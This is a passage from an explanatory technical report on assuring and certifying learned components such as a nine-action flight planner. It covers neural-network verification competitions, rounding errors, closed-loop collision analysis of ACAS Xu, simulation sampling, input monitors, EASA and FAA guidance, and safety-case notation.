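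The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. This selection from the 2026 competition gives the best result by any one tool on each set of problems.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Collins Aerospace estimator of a component's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
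| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network, yet the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all the problems involving it. Some of those problems changed only one pixel of an image, so the region to search was tiny. But no tool solved more than 38 of 60 problems on classifiers that Ladner and colleagues chose partly because they had been hard to verify before.

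The nine-action planner has at most about 1.3 million parameters, which is small enough for verifiers to handle. Its twenty inputs are a bigger problem, because a tool may have to split the input space into smaller regions and check each one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Good tools split only where they need to, but a proof over a narrow region, such as cruise near a single storm, is still much more realistic than one over every flight condition. A planner based on a language model is even harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet most tools failed to solve at least a third of the verification problems for them.

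ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. The gap could reflect real progress or a fault in ACT. The competition penalises a false claim of proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this problem set, had removed most problems with known counterexamples from it. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributed largely to a late software bug. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, in a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

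An applicant therefore can't submit a verifier's "proved" result as evidence without also showing that the verifier is trustworthy. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually output a proof along with the answer. A much simpler program could then check each step of the proof, and engineers would need to assure only that program. This approach is especially attractive for tools like Vibecheck, the runner-up, most of which was written by an AI coding assistant in two months.

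The competition's input format now also lets developers write a property about two networks at once, which may help with updates. For example, they could check whether a retrained planner ever scores an action very differently from the previous version in a given region. They would still need to test the new version, but this check could show where to concentrate the tests.

### When rounding breaks a proof

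Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while an aircraft's computer rounds after each operation. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because rounding removes the 1. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A network performs thousands of additions, and different computers may do them in different orders. If two actions have almost the same score, the rounding can change which one the planner selects.

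In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that this problem occurs in practice by constructing images that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved for image classifiers. The proofs held for the ideal network but not for the program that ran it.

The competition has had the same difficulty with counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a limit only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region. If its output meets the condition for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but judges can't use the result to reject another tool's proof. The outcome under this rule still depends on which software and processor calculate the output.

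Engineers can require the property to hold with a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists one such verifier, PyRAT. In either case, the aircraft must run the same calculation that the proof covers, so engineers would need to recheck the proof if they changed the processor or switched to a faster mathematics library.

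### Why correct advisories can still end in a collision

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single use of a network. In flight, the system runs every second in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the next input and possibly the next advisory. A turn that looks correct when it is advised can lead to a position from which every later advisory is too late to avoid a collision.

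Bak and Tran examined the closed loop by working backwards from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all of these collision states into small groups by position, heading and speed, with 1,267,200 groups in the coarsest version. For each group, the software calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those states would have produced the required advisory. It repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, the distance at which the system starts to operate.

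The method rounds position, speed and heading before running the network, which makes the number of states finite. It then only has to run the network on each rounded state, so the network's size and type hardly matter. When the software found a collision in the rounded system, Bak and Tran replayed it in the original system.

The search used conditions chosen to be as favourable as possible, with perfect sensors, an ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. It still found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one, the intruder was catching up from behind and the ownship was already moving clear when the networks commanded a turn back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory changed shortly before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from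 −180 to +180 degrees. These two values mean the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran did prove a narrower claim, that the rounded system avoids every collision when the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It has little practical value for most drones, since 1,000 feet per second is faster than sound at an airliner's cruising altitude. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision. The proof also applies only if the aircraft rounds the inputs before the network receives them.

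These results show that verifying properties of single advisories can't replace analysing whole encounters. They don't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype. Bak and Tran also didn't test the original table, so some of the collisions may come from the underlying policy instead of the compression.

An earlier analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system took 227 hours of processor time, even with both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran's method handled the same two speeds in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Computing time still rises steeply with the number of quantities to track, and the nine-action planner depends on storms, fuel and several other aircraft. A complete closed-loop proof therefore looks infeasible for now.

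A different approach is to prove that the aircraft can never leave a safe set, much like the set K used for masking. The 2026 competition included twelve problems of this type, with two to six state variables, and three tools solved them all. For the regional jet, this would be easier to prove about the mask, the checker and the fallback than about the planner. Such a proof can assume that the planner picks the worst allowed action, so retraining the planner would not invalidate the proof.

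### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can include wind, sensor noise and pilot delay that would make a proof too complex. The simplest way to use one is to generate encounters at random and count the failures. Bak and Tran tried this with 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were closing vertically. At that rate, about 93% of batches would contain no collisions, so a developer who ran a single batch of these vertical encounters would probably have concluded that the system had no such failures.

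Rare-event sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. In one version, importance sampling, engineers draw encounters from a distribution g that favours dangerous ones, instead of from the distribution f that represents traffic. They estimate the failure probability as

p ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ),

where N is the number of runs, xᵢ is an encounter, and I is 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. If the engineers make a type of encounter ten times as common as in traffic, each collision of that type counts for a tenth.

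The published figures are enough for an example. In the same-altitude runs, every collision had an ownship slower than about 460 feet per second and an intruder faster than about 920. Bak and Tran drew the speeds evenly from 100 to 1,200 and from 0 to 1,200, so a share of (360/1,100) × (280/1,200), or about 7.6%, of encounters fell in this corner. If all 1.5 million runs were in the corner, we would expect about 224 collisions instead of 17. Each would have a weight of 0.076, so

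p ≈ (224 / 1,500,000) × 0.076 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one collision in 88,000 encounters. The estimate is the same as with ordinary sampling, but its typical random error falls from about 24% to about 7%.

However, the backward search also found a same-altitude collision with the ownship at 882 feet per second, well outside the corner. Sampling only the corner would never find it. Engineers choose g based on the failures they already know about, so they also have to spread some runs across the rest of the space.

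The estimate also depends on the simulated traffic. If only 1% of real encounters fell in the dangerous corner instead of 7.6%, the same networks would have a collision probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Earlier simulations of the networks, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, gave a probability of about 10⁻⁴. These figures are per encounter, and converting them to a rate per flight hour would require knowing how often aircraft meet. More runs would reduce the random error but would not determine which traffic model is right.

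When nobody knows where the failures are, engineers can use splitting. They run many encounters, keep those in which the aircraft come closest, and restart copies of them with new random disturbances. If a tenth of the runs at each of five successive stages get through, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵, and 1,000 runs per stage may give a usable estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million runs to expect 100 failures. Another method, adaptive stress testing, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find the most likely disturbances that cause a failure. Researchers have applied it to ACAS X. Stress testing produces examples of failures, but by itself it doesn't estimate their probability.

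### Learned controllers in military aircraft

Learned controllers have flown full-size aircraft in military tests. In a 2020 simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The agent had perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft lacks. DARPA and the US Air Force then moved testing to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and hand control to experimental software. The Guardrails filter described earlier also flew on this aircraft.

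| | X-62A | Gripen E |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 21, from December 2022 to September 2023 | 3, from 28 May to 3 June 2025 |
| People aboard | Safety pilots who could disconnect the software | A safety pilot who could take back control |
| Task | Close-range combat manoeuvres, including against a crewed F-16 | Manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range, and cues to the pilot on when to fire |
| Limits | Air Force training rules, and automatic cut-offs in the aircraft | A test plan, with weapon decisions left to the pilot |
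| Published results | Pilots didn't need the safety switch in the dogfights; DARPA did not say who won | The agent completed the flights; Saab gave no overall success rate |

In the X-62A tests, the aircraft flew within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then the Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat during another demonstration, with a safety pilot behind him. The Air Force has since begun equipping six more F-16s to run such software under a programme called VENOM. A pilot on board can start and stop the software. DARPA's AIR programme extends the work to combat at longer range with several aircraft.

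The Gripen flights used Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, on a Saab fighter. The Gripen's design separates flight-critical software from mission software, which let Saab add the agent without rewriting the part that keeps the aircraft under control. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft.

These flights are good evidence that a network trained largely in simulation can control a real fighter under supervision, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable. Even if the X-62A had flown the same controller 21 times without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the accident rate would still be 13% per flight. But engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software during those flights, so no single version flew all 21. The safety pilots may also have made the tests safer just by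 being ready to intervene.

Military permission for a test flight covers less than a civil type certificate. The test authority accepts the risk for a particular aircraft, a trained crew with ejection seats, and a stated set of manoeuvres in controlled airspace, and it can stop the programme after any flight. A civil regulator approves a design for a whole fleet carrying passengers and flown by ordinary crews, often for decades, and requires the applicant to show that the design meets published rules. The military results could supply some of this evidence, for example that the fallback works at high speed, but the applicant would still have to produce the rest.

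### Will test results hold in service?

Suppose developers show that a planner is safe with a probability of at least 99.9% in the conditions they tested. That figure may no longer apply if an airline then uses the planner at mountain airports that the tests did not include.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part guarantee in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They first use test data to build a model with a range for each uncertain probability, and from it calculate an upper limit, β, on the chance of an unsafe run. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the chance, γ, that the new environment lies outside the model's ranges. They can then conclude, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β.

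If β is 0.001 and γ is 0.05, the developers can't claim an overall risk below about 5%, because they know nothing about safety when the model is wrong. Strengthening the original proof to make β fifty times smaller would hardly change the total. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated route-following task and a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images. It reliably distinguished the original conditions from changed ones, but it needs a set of new data, so it can't judge a single input in flight.

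### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

For that purpose, the aircraft needs a monitor that estimates whether the current input is within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the developers designed the learned component for. Werner explains that developers should define the ODD with ranges and distributions for each parameter, which also lets them specify what the component does outside the ODD.

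The simplest monitor checks each of the planner's twenty inputs against its permitted range. This check is easy to assure but misses unusual combinations. For example, a jet can normally be at 35,000 feet or flying at 130 knots, but it should not be doing both at once. More elaborate monitors measure how far an input is from the training data, or run several separately trained networks and raise an alarm when they disagree. These monitors catch more, but their errors are harder to predict.

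Every such monitor must balance missing unfamiliar inputs against raising false alarms. In image recognition, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) set their ODIN detector to accept 95% of familiar images. At that setting, it also accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar images in one test, compared with 34.7% for a simpler method. These rates come from particular image collections and can't be transferred to flight data, but they illustrate the scale of the problem. A planner that makes a proposal every five seconds makes 720 an hour, so a monitor that rejects 5% of familiar inputs would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

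The monitor checks an input every five seconds, so to raise only one false alarm in 100 hours, it could wrongly reject no more than 1 in 72,000 familiar inputs. At such a tolerant setting, it would probably miss many more unfamiliar ones. Engineers could instead require three rejections in a row before an alarm, which would reduce a 5% false-alarm rate to about 1 in 8,000 if the errors were independent. But consecutive inputs are very similar, so one false rejection will often be followed by others.

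The miss rate is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. Developers can record thousands of hours of normal flight to count false alarms, but they can only test the monitor on unfamiliar conditions they have thought of. Unfamiliar conditions are also an imperfect sign of a bad proposal, because the planner may handle a new airport well and may still make a bad proposal in ordinary weather.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the system can disconnect the planner, hold a safe path and leave the planning to the crew. The monitor would not help with an altitude sensor that reads 1,000 feet too high, because the false reading may look exactly like one from a normal flight.

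## What do regulators ask of machine-learning components?

Monitors, proofs and simulated encounters help an applicant only if the regulator accepts them as evidence. No binding aviation rule yet specifies what evidence an applicant must provide for a learned component. EASA has published detailed guidance and begun to turn it into rules, while the FAA decides what evidence to require project by project. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard that both regulators could accept.

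### What force does each document have?

EASA calls its guidance a Concept Paper, and in the foreword to Issue 02 (March 2024) it describes the objectives as usable but not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The paper isn't law, but it can bind a manufacturer when EASA refers to it in a special condition or in a Certification Review Item, which records how EASA and the applicant will settle an open question in one project. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

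EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It describes the document as the last concept paper planned under the roadmap. EASA still listed it as a proposal in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, and no final version seems to have appeared by December.

The rules themselves are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment, which it describes as a new set of detailed specifications for the safe use of AI in aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the four parts of the rulemaking task behind the notice. The first two create a general framework and the accepted methods for meeting it. The other two adapt the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design, drones and airports. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries. Unmanned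 Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second notice is to follow. EASA planned it for 2026 but doesn't appear to have published it. Adopting the first notice alone would therefore probably not change the rules for approving the regional jet.

The joint committee's standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has slipped repeatedly. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. After publication, regulators would still have to recognise it as an accepted means of compliance, as they did DO-178C.

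| Document | Kind | Status in late 2026 | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024 | Machine learning, mainly supervised, at Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft specifications | Comments closed in February 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
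| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Published in 2024 | Learned systems first, learning systems later |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Industry standard | Draft | Frozen models from supervised learning, up to Level C |

The NPA covers unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data that have no right answers attached. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from written facts and rules.

### From a V to a W

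Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They write requirements down the left side, from the aircraft to the system to the software, then test each level against its requirements up the right side. This works when people design the software from the requirements, but a trained network gets its design from data, so EASA adds a second V for the learning. In the first V, developers prepare the data, train the model and check it on their own computers. In the second, they put the model on the aircraft's computer and integrate it with everything around it. The resulting W came from a 2020 research project by EASA and Daedalean, and the joint committee has also adopted it.

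EASA calls the work along the W "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition, which requires adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new and slightly disturbed inputs. The table applies the steps to the nine-action planner.

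| Step | What the developers do | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | State what the planner proposes, to whom, and what follows if it is wrong | Requirements and a safety assessment |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Set the permitted ranges and combinations of the twenty inputs | A description to compare with data and tests |
| Data | Collect, label and clean flight records | Data requirements, sources and quality checks |
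| Separate datasets | Divide the records into training, validation and test sets | A list of the flights in each set |
| Training | Choose a network and adjust its weights | Settings, software versions, random seeds and the frozen weights |
| Model verification | Measure performance and robustness on unseen data | Test results and a limit on the error for new inputs |
| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | A comparison of both versions, plus the usual software evidence |
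| Integration | Test the planner with real sensors, checker and displays | Results traced to the system's requirements |
| Monitoring in service | Record proposals and look for changes | Flight records, incident reports and reasons for each update |

EASA's published diagram of the W also includes independent verification of the data and the learning. For the planner, a second team could examine how the first team chose and labelled the flights. This is learning assurance's closest equivalent to the independent code review in DO-178C.

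### The ODD as a substitute for traceability

Engineers can't trace a particular turn by the planner to a requirement, but they can show that the planner made it in conditions for which they had trained and tested the network. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA therefore treats the declared domain of operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The whole system has an operational domain, and the learned part has a more detailed operational design domain (ODD). For instance, the jet may be cleared to fly in icing while the planner is not.

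Werner cites EASA's requirement that the ODD also provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data. To check whether the data are complete, developers might divide each of the twenty inputs into five bands. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations, far more than any airline could record. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of inputs. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of bands, so developers would need examples of 4,750 combinations, less any that are physically impossible. This is manageable, but it may miss a dangerous situation that arises only when three conditions occur together, such as low fuel, a strong headwind and a storm over the airport.

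Data quality is harder to establish for a planner than for a camera system, because the label for each example is an action that somebody judged to be right. Developers could ask three captains to label each situation and keep only the situations on which all three agree. This would make the labels more reliable but remove many of the hard cases.

Manufacturers also have to divide the data carefully into training and test sets. A 90-minute flight, recorded every five seconds, gives 1,080 situations, and neighbouring ones are almost identical. Splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set, and the network would score well by memorizing them. Each flight must therefore go entirely into one set. If the manufacturer wants to claim that the planner works at unfamiliar airports, all the data from each airport must also go into one set.

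### How much can a test set prove?

One of EASA's objectives asks for quantified limits on how much worse a model may do on new inputs. The simplest limit comes from testing. If experts reject a share e of the planner's proposals in n independent test situations, then with 95% confidence the true share in the same kind of flying is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 10,000 situations, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points. To reduce it to 0.1 points, the developers need about 1.5 million situations. These situations must be independent, so consecutive moments of one flight don't count separately.

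A theoretical limit can start from the training data instead. It must allow for every network that training could have produced. With k weights of 32 bits each, there are 2³²ᵏ possible networks, and for m independent training examples the allowance becomes

√((32k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m).

With a million examples, this limit is about 15 percentage points for a network of 2,000 weights. For a network of 1.3 million weights it is 380 points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Researchers have found tighter formulas, but in practice developers rely mostly on testing. EASA supported a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives, and this was one of its topics.

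Even the best of these figures falls far short of aviation's numerical targets. Testing a million and a half situations would show only that at most about one proposal in 1,000 is bad. Learning assurance therefore relies on careful work rather than a measured failure rate, as development assurance for software does.

### From the laboratory to the fleet

Developers train the model on powerful computers and often compress it for the aircraft, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, this rounding can shift each one by up to 0.004. Such shifts can change which action the planner proposes when two actions have close scores, but they seldom matter when one action scores far above the rest. EASA asks developers to document these conversions and show that they don't degrade the model's behaviour.

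Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers can't confirm this by testing each software or hardware item separately. One processor may prepare the inputs while another runs the network, so only the combination behaves like the planner. The draft standard therefore treats the models and their data processing as one unit, called a machine-learning constituent. A constituent may consist of several items or form part of one. Below that level, DO-178C and DO-254 apply unchanged. A manufacturer that later changes the processor has to work out which of the objectives it must meet again.

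EASA advises authorities to ask how, after certification, an operator will detect falling performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. If an airline moves the regional jet from northern Europe to routes with frequent tropical storms, the mix of inputs changes even if each input stays within its permitted range. To detect this, the manufacturer could compare each month's inputs with the training data and count how often crews and the checker reject proposals. The recordings would also help accident investigators.

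### Reinforcement learning is mostly outside the present guidance

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, reinforcement learning suits planning, but EASA will at first accept only components trained offline by supervised learning. The first issue of ED-324 / ARP6983 has the same limit. SAE International and EUROCAE leave reinforcement learning to a second issue, and EUROCAE lists a report on the gaps for June 2027. A planner trained by reinforcement learning is therefore outside the first issue, even if its weights are frozen.

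Proposed Issue 03 brings reinforcement learning into EASA's guidance. According to the summary of its opening chapters, developers must show that their training scenarios, as well as their data, are correct, complete and representative. Developers can't fix all the examples before training begins, as they do in supervised learning, because the network's own actions help determine which situations it meets. If holding patterns earn a low reward early in training, the network will seldom enter one again and will learn little about leaving one when fuel is running low. A list of starting scenarios would not reveal this gap, so developers would also have to record which situations the network reached and compare them with the ODD.

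They would presumably need evidence for the simulator and the reward too. Suppose the reward is −1,000 for coming too close to another aircraft and −1 for each minute of delay. Ignoring discounting, the network's expected reward rises whenever it saves a minute by accepting a risk below 1 in 1,000 of coming too close. A reviewer can calculate this trade-off by hand before training begins, so the reward is one of the few parts of a learned planner that people can check line by line.

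An applicant who can't wait might turn the problem into supervised learning, as researchers did when they trained networks to reproduce the ACAS Xu table. A manufacturer could have a slow search program, or a reinforcement-learning system on the ground, choose the action for several million situations, ask pilots to review a sample, and train the network on the results. The network would then count as supervised, but a bad reward or an unrealistic simulator would still harm it through the labels, so a regulator would be right to ask about both.

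Planners based on language models face a different obstacle, because a manufacturer that buys an off-the-shelf model usually can't inspect its training data, so much of the first V would be missing. Proposed Issue 03 covers these planners, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a cautious route for off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance.

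EASA's worked examples offer limited help to developers of a planner. The aircraft examples in Issue 02 are a visual landing aid, a tool that suggests radio frequencies, automatic taxiing and an imagined assistant called Proxima, and EASA only partially applied the guidance to its examples. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list camera detection of traffic and runways as the examples for airworthiness and air operations, apart from maintenance.

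### The limit on assurance level, and a proposed exception

Both EASA's initial policy and the draft standard stop at Level C, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. This caution is sensible because nobody has much service experience with learned components, and an error in a Level A component could destroy an aircraft.

Proposed Issue 03 could soften such requirements by allowing a one-level reduction in the assurance level required of an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A conventional safety assessment counts the harm a function could do but gives no credit for the harm it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a dedicated EASA board would decide each case, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level would never fall below a defined minimum. The exact wording is in EASA's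 draft, which may change after the consultation.

The effect on the planner depends on its worst error. If a bad proposal could contribute to a fatal descent, the first exclusion probably applies and the planner stays at Level C. A diversion aid whose errors have at most major effects might go from C to D, if the floor permits. A reduction would be most valuable for a function that needs Level B, because one step down would bring it to Level C, where learned components are acceptable. It is unclear whether EASA would allow a reduction for that purpose.

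The argument for the proposal is that if a planner prevents five accidents for each one it causes, keeping it out of the cockpit means more people die. But the benefit is hard to prove. Suppose crews make a serious planning mistake on 1 flight in 10,000 and the planner halves that rate. A trial would need about 470,000 flights with the planner and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Accidents are much rarer than mistakes, so a trial that counted accidents would have to be far larger.

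EASA's draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on ordinary flights without influencing them. Applicants can use these to collect proposals inexpensively and compare them with what crews did, but not to learn what would have happened if a rejected or unflown proposal had been followed. The reduction in the applicant's work is also somewhat circular, because the estimated benefit assumes that the planner works as well in service as in the trial, and the applicant then does less of the work that would support that assumption.

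### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

The EU's AI Act applies to most of aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. When the Commission adopts rules under that regulation for AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to turn these requirements into aviation specifications. A manufacturer would then show compliance to EASA as part of ordinary certification.

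Much of the Act is already familiar to aviation. Its article on data governance matches the data steps of learning assurance, and its article on risk management resembles a safety assessment. Waller's slides map the ethics objectives in EASA's guidance, such as avoiding unfair bias, to articles of the Act. They also include the risk of de-skilling, which matters more for a cockpit planner than for many other AI systems, because crews who seldom plan a diversion may become worse at judging one.

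The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The European Commission proposed amending both the Act and the Basic Regulation in its *digital omnibusförordning om AI* (2025), the Swedish text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the final version took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

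The manufacturer's duties for the regional jet would come from the amended aviation rules, so neither date is a direct deadline for the jet. The delay gives EASA more time, though. EASA had worried that ED-324 would arrive too late to support the new rules, and the standard has since fallen at least another six months behind schedule.

### How the FAA's approach differs

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA proposes to work within the existing approval system and to add new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short. It wants to start with narrow, less critical functions and with lower-risk operations such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. The roadmap is a strategy and contains no detailed certification requirements.

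| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General guidance first, then approvals | Individual projects first, then general guidance |
| Project document | Special condition or Certification Review Item | Issue paper |
| Emphasis | How developers produced the model | How the finished model performs |
| Starting point | Levels 1 and 2, no higher than DAL C | Advisory functions, for example at DAL D |

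The difference in emphasis has led to a dispute over ED-324 / ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model. At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence.

The FAA asks first about precision, meaning how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data. It also asks how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain, how much error to expect on new inputs, what statistical confidence the results have, how much small changes in the input affect the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

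Some of these are hard to apply to a planner. Precision is measured against an agreed right answer, and often a planner's task has none. Sensitivity is simple to measure when the output is a number, such as the remaining runway length, but a planner's output jumps from one action to another. Moving a storm by 100 metres may change "keep course" to "right 30 degrees" without anything being wrong. Developers could instead measure how much the nine scores change, and look closely at jumps between opposite actions.

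As the FAA points out, a well-documented process can still produce a poor network. But an inspector needs to know how the developers chose the data to judge whether the test flights resemble flights in service. Because testing will miss most of a planner's rare errors, regulators would need evidence from both the development process and the test flights.

### The first approvals

The FAA's best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose it as a trial because little could go wrong. It sent the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's standards for aircraft equipment. The network had to meet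 the normal requirements for Level D, even though it was only part of a larger program.

The case is encouraging for makers of advisory tools but less informative about planners. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation, so Collins presumably had a right answer to compare with each output. A pilot also has plenty of time to ignore a poor suggestion. Embraer's runway alert likewise leaves the action to the crew.

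EASA has a special condition on machine learning, which directs applicants to the guidance for Level 1. The UK's civil aviation regulator, the CAA, has drafted one too. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework and explains that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover such systems. These conditions let a project go ahead before general rules exist, but the applicant and regulator must negotiate the details each time.

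In a notice on AI, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) says that the risks from unclear low-level requirements and their verification may be hard to quantify in a safety case, and that it can't yet prescribe how to resolve them "without architectural mitigation". In other words, it expects the design around a learned component to provide protection, such as a checker and a fallback.

### What pilots and manufacturers object to

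Pilots object most strongly to opacity. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the comments about the NPA, reports that the European Cockpit Association regards black-box systems as unsuitable. Taken strictly, this would exclude any planner built on a neural network. EASA is less strict in its guidance. It asks for a technical explanation for developers and investigators and a short, timely one for the crew. Where nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, it expects additional safety measures.

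Manufacturers worry more about having to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that separate European and American processes could make learned systems too expensive to build. They want both regulators to recognise ED-324 / ARP6983 and to accept each other's findings under the existing EU-US safety agreement. They also propose joint pilot projects.

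The FAA and EASA already have some contact through the rulemaking. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA in the group that helped EASA draft the NPA, along with Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon. Companies with products to sell have knowledge that a regulator lacks, but they also have an interest in rules they can meet, so comments from pilots and smaller firms are useful for balance.

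For now, a manufacturer that wanted to sell the regional jet in both Europe and the United States would have to document the whole development process for EASA and measure the finished planner against the FAA's six characteristics. The two sets of evidence overlap a good deal, and it makes sense to plan data collection for both from the start, because missing flight records are harder to recreate later than missing reports.

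## What would a complete safety case contain?

A safety case explains in writing how the claims supported by flight records, proofs and test results together cover the ways the planner could cause an accident. For example, ten thousand sensible diversions support one claim and a proof about the mask supports another. Without the explanation, this evidence doesn't show that the jet is safe. Writing the explanation down lets other people look for flaws in it.

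### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular use and environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. It contains claims, which are statements that can be true or false, and evidence, such as test reports. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to believe the claims.

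Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram.

| Element | Shape | Example for the regional jet |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The checker refuses descents towards high ground |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately for climb, cruise and approach |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Report on tests with seeded unsafe descents |
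| Context | Rounded box | This version of the network, at the listed airports |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The surveyed heights of mountains are correct |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why these three phases are enough |

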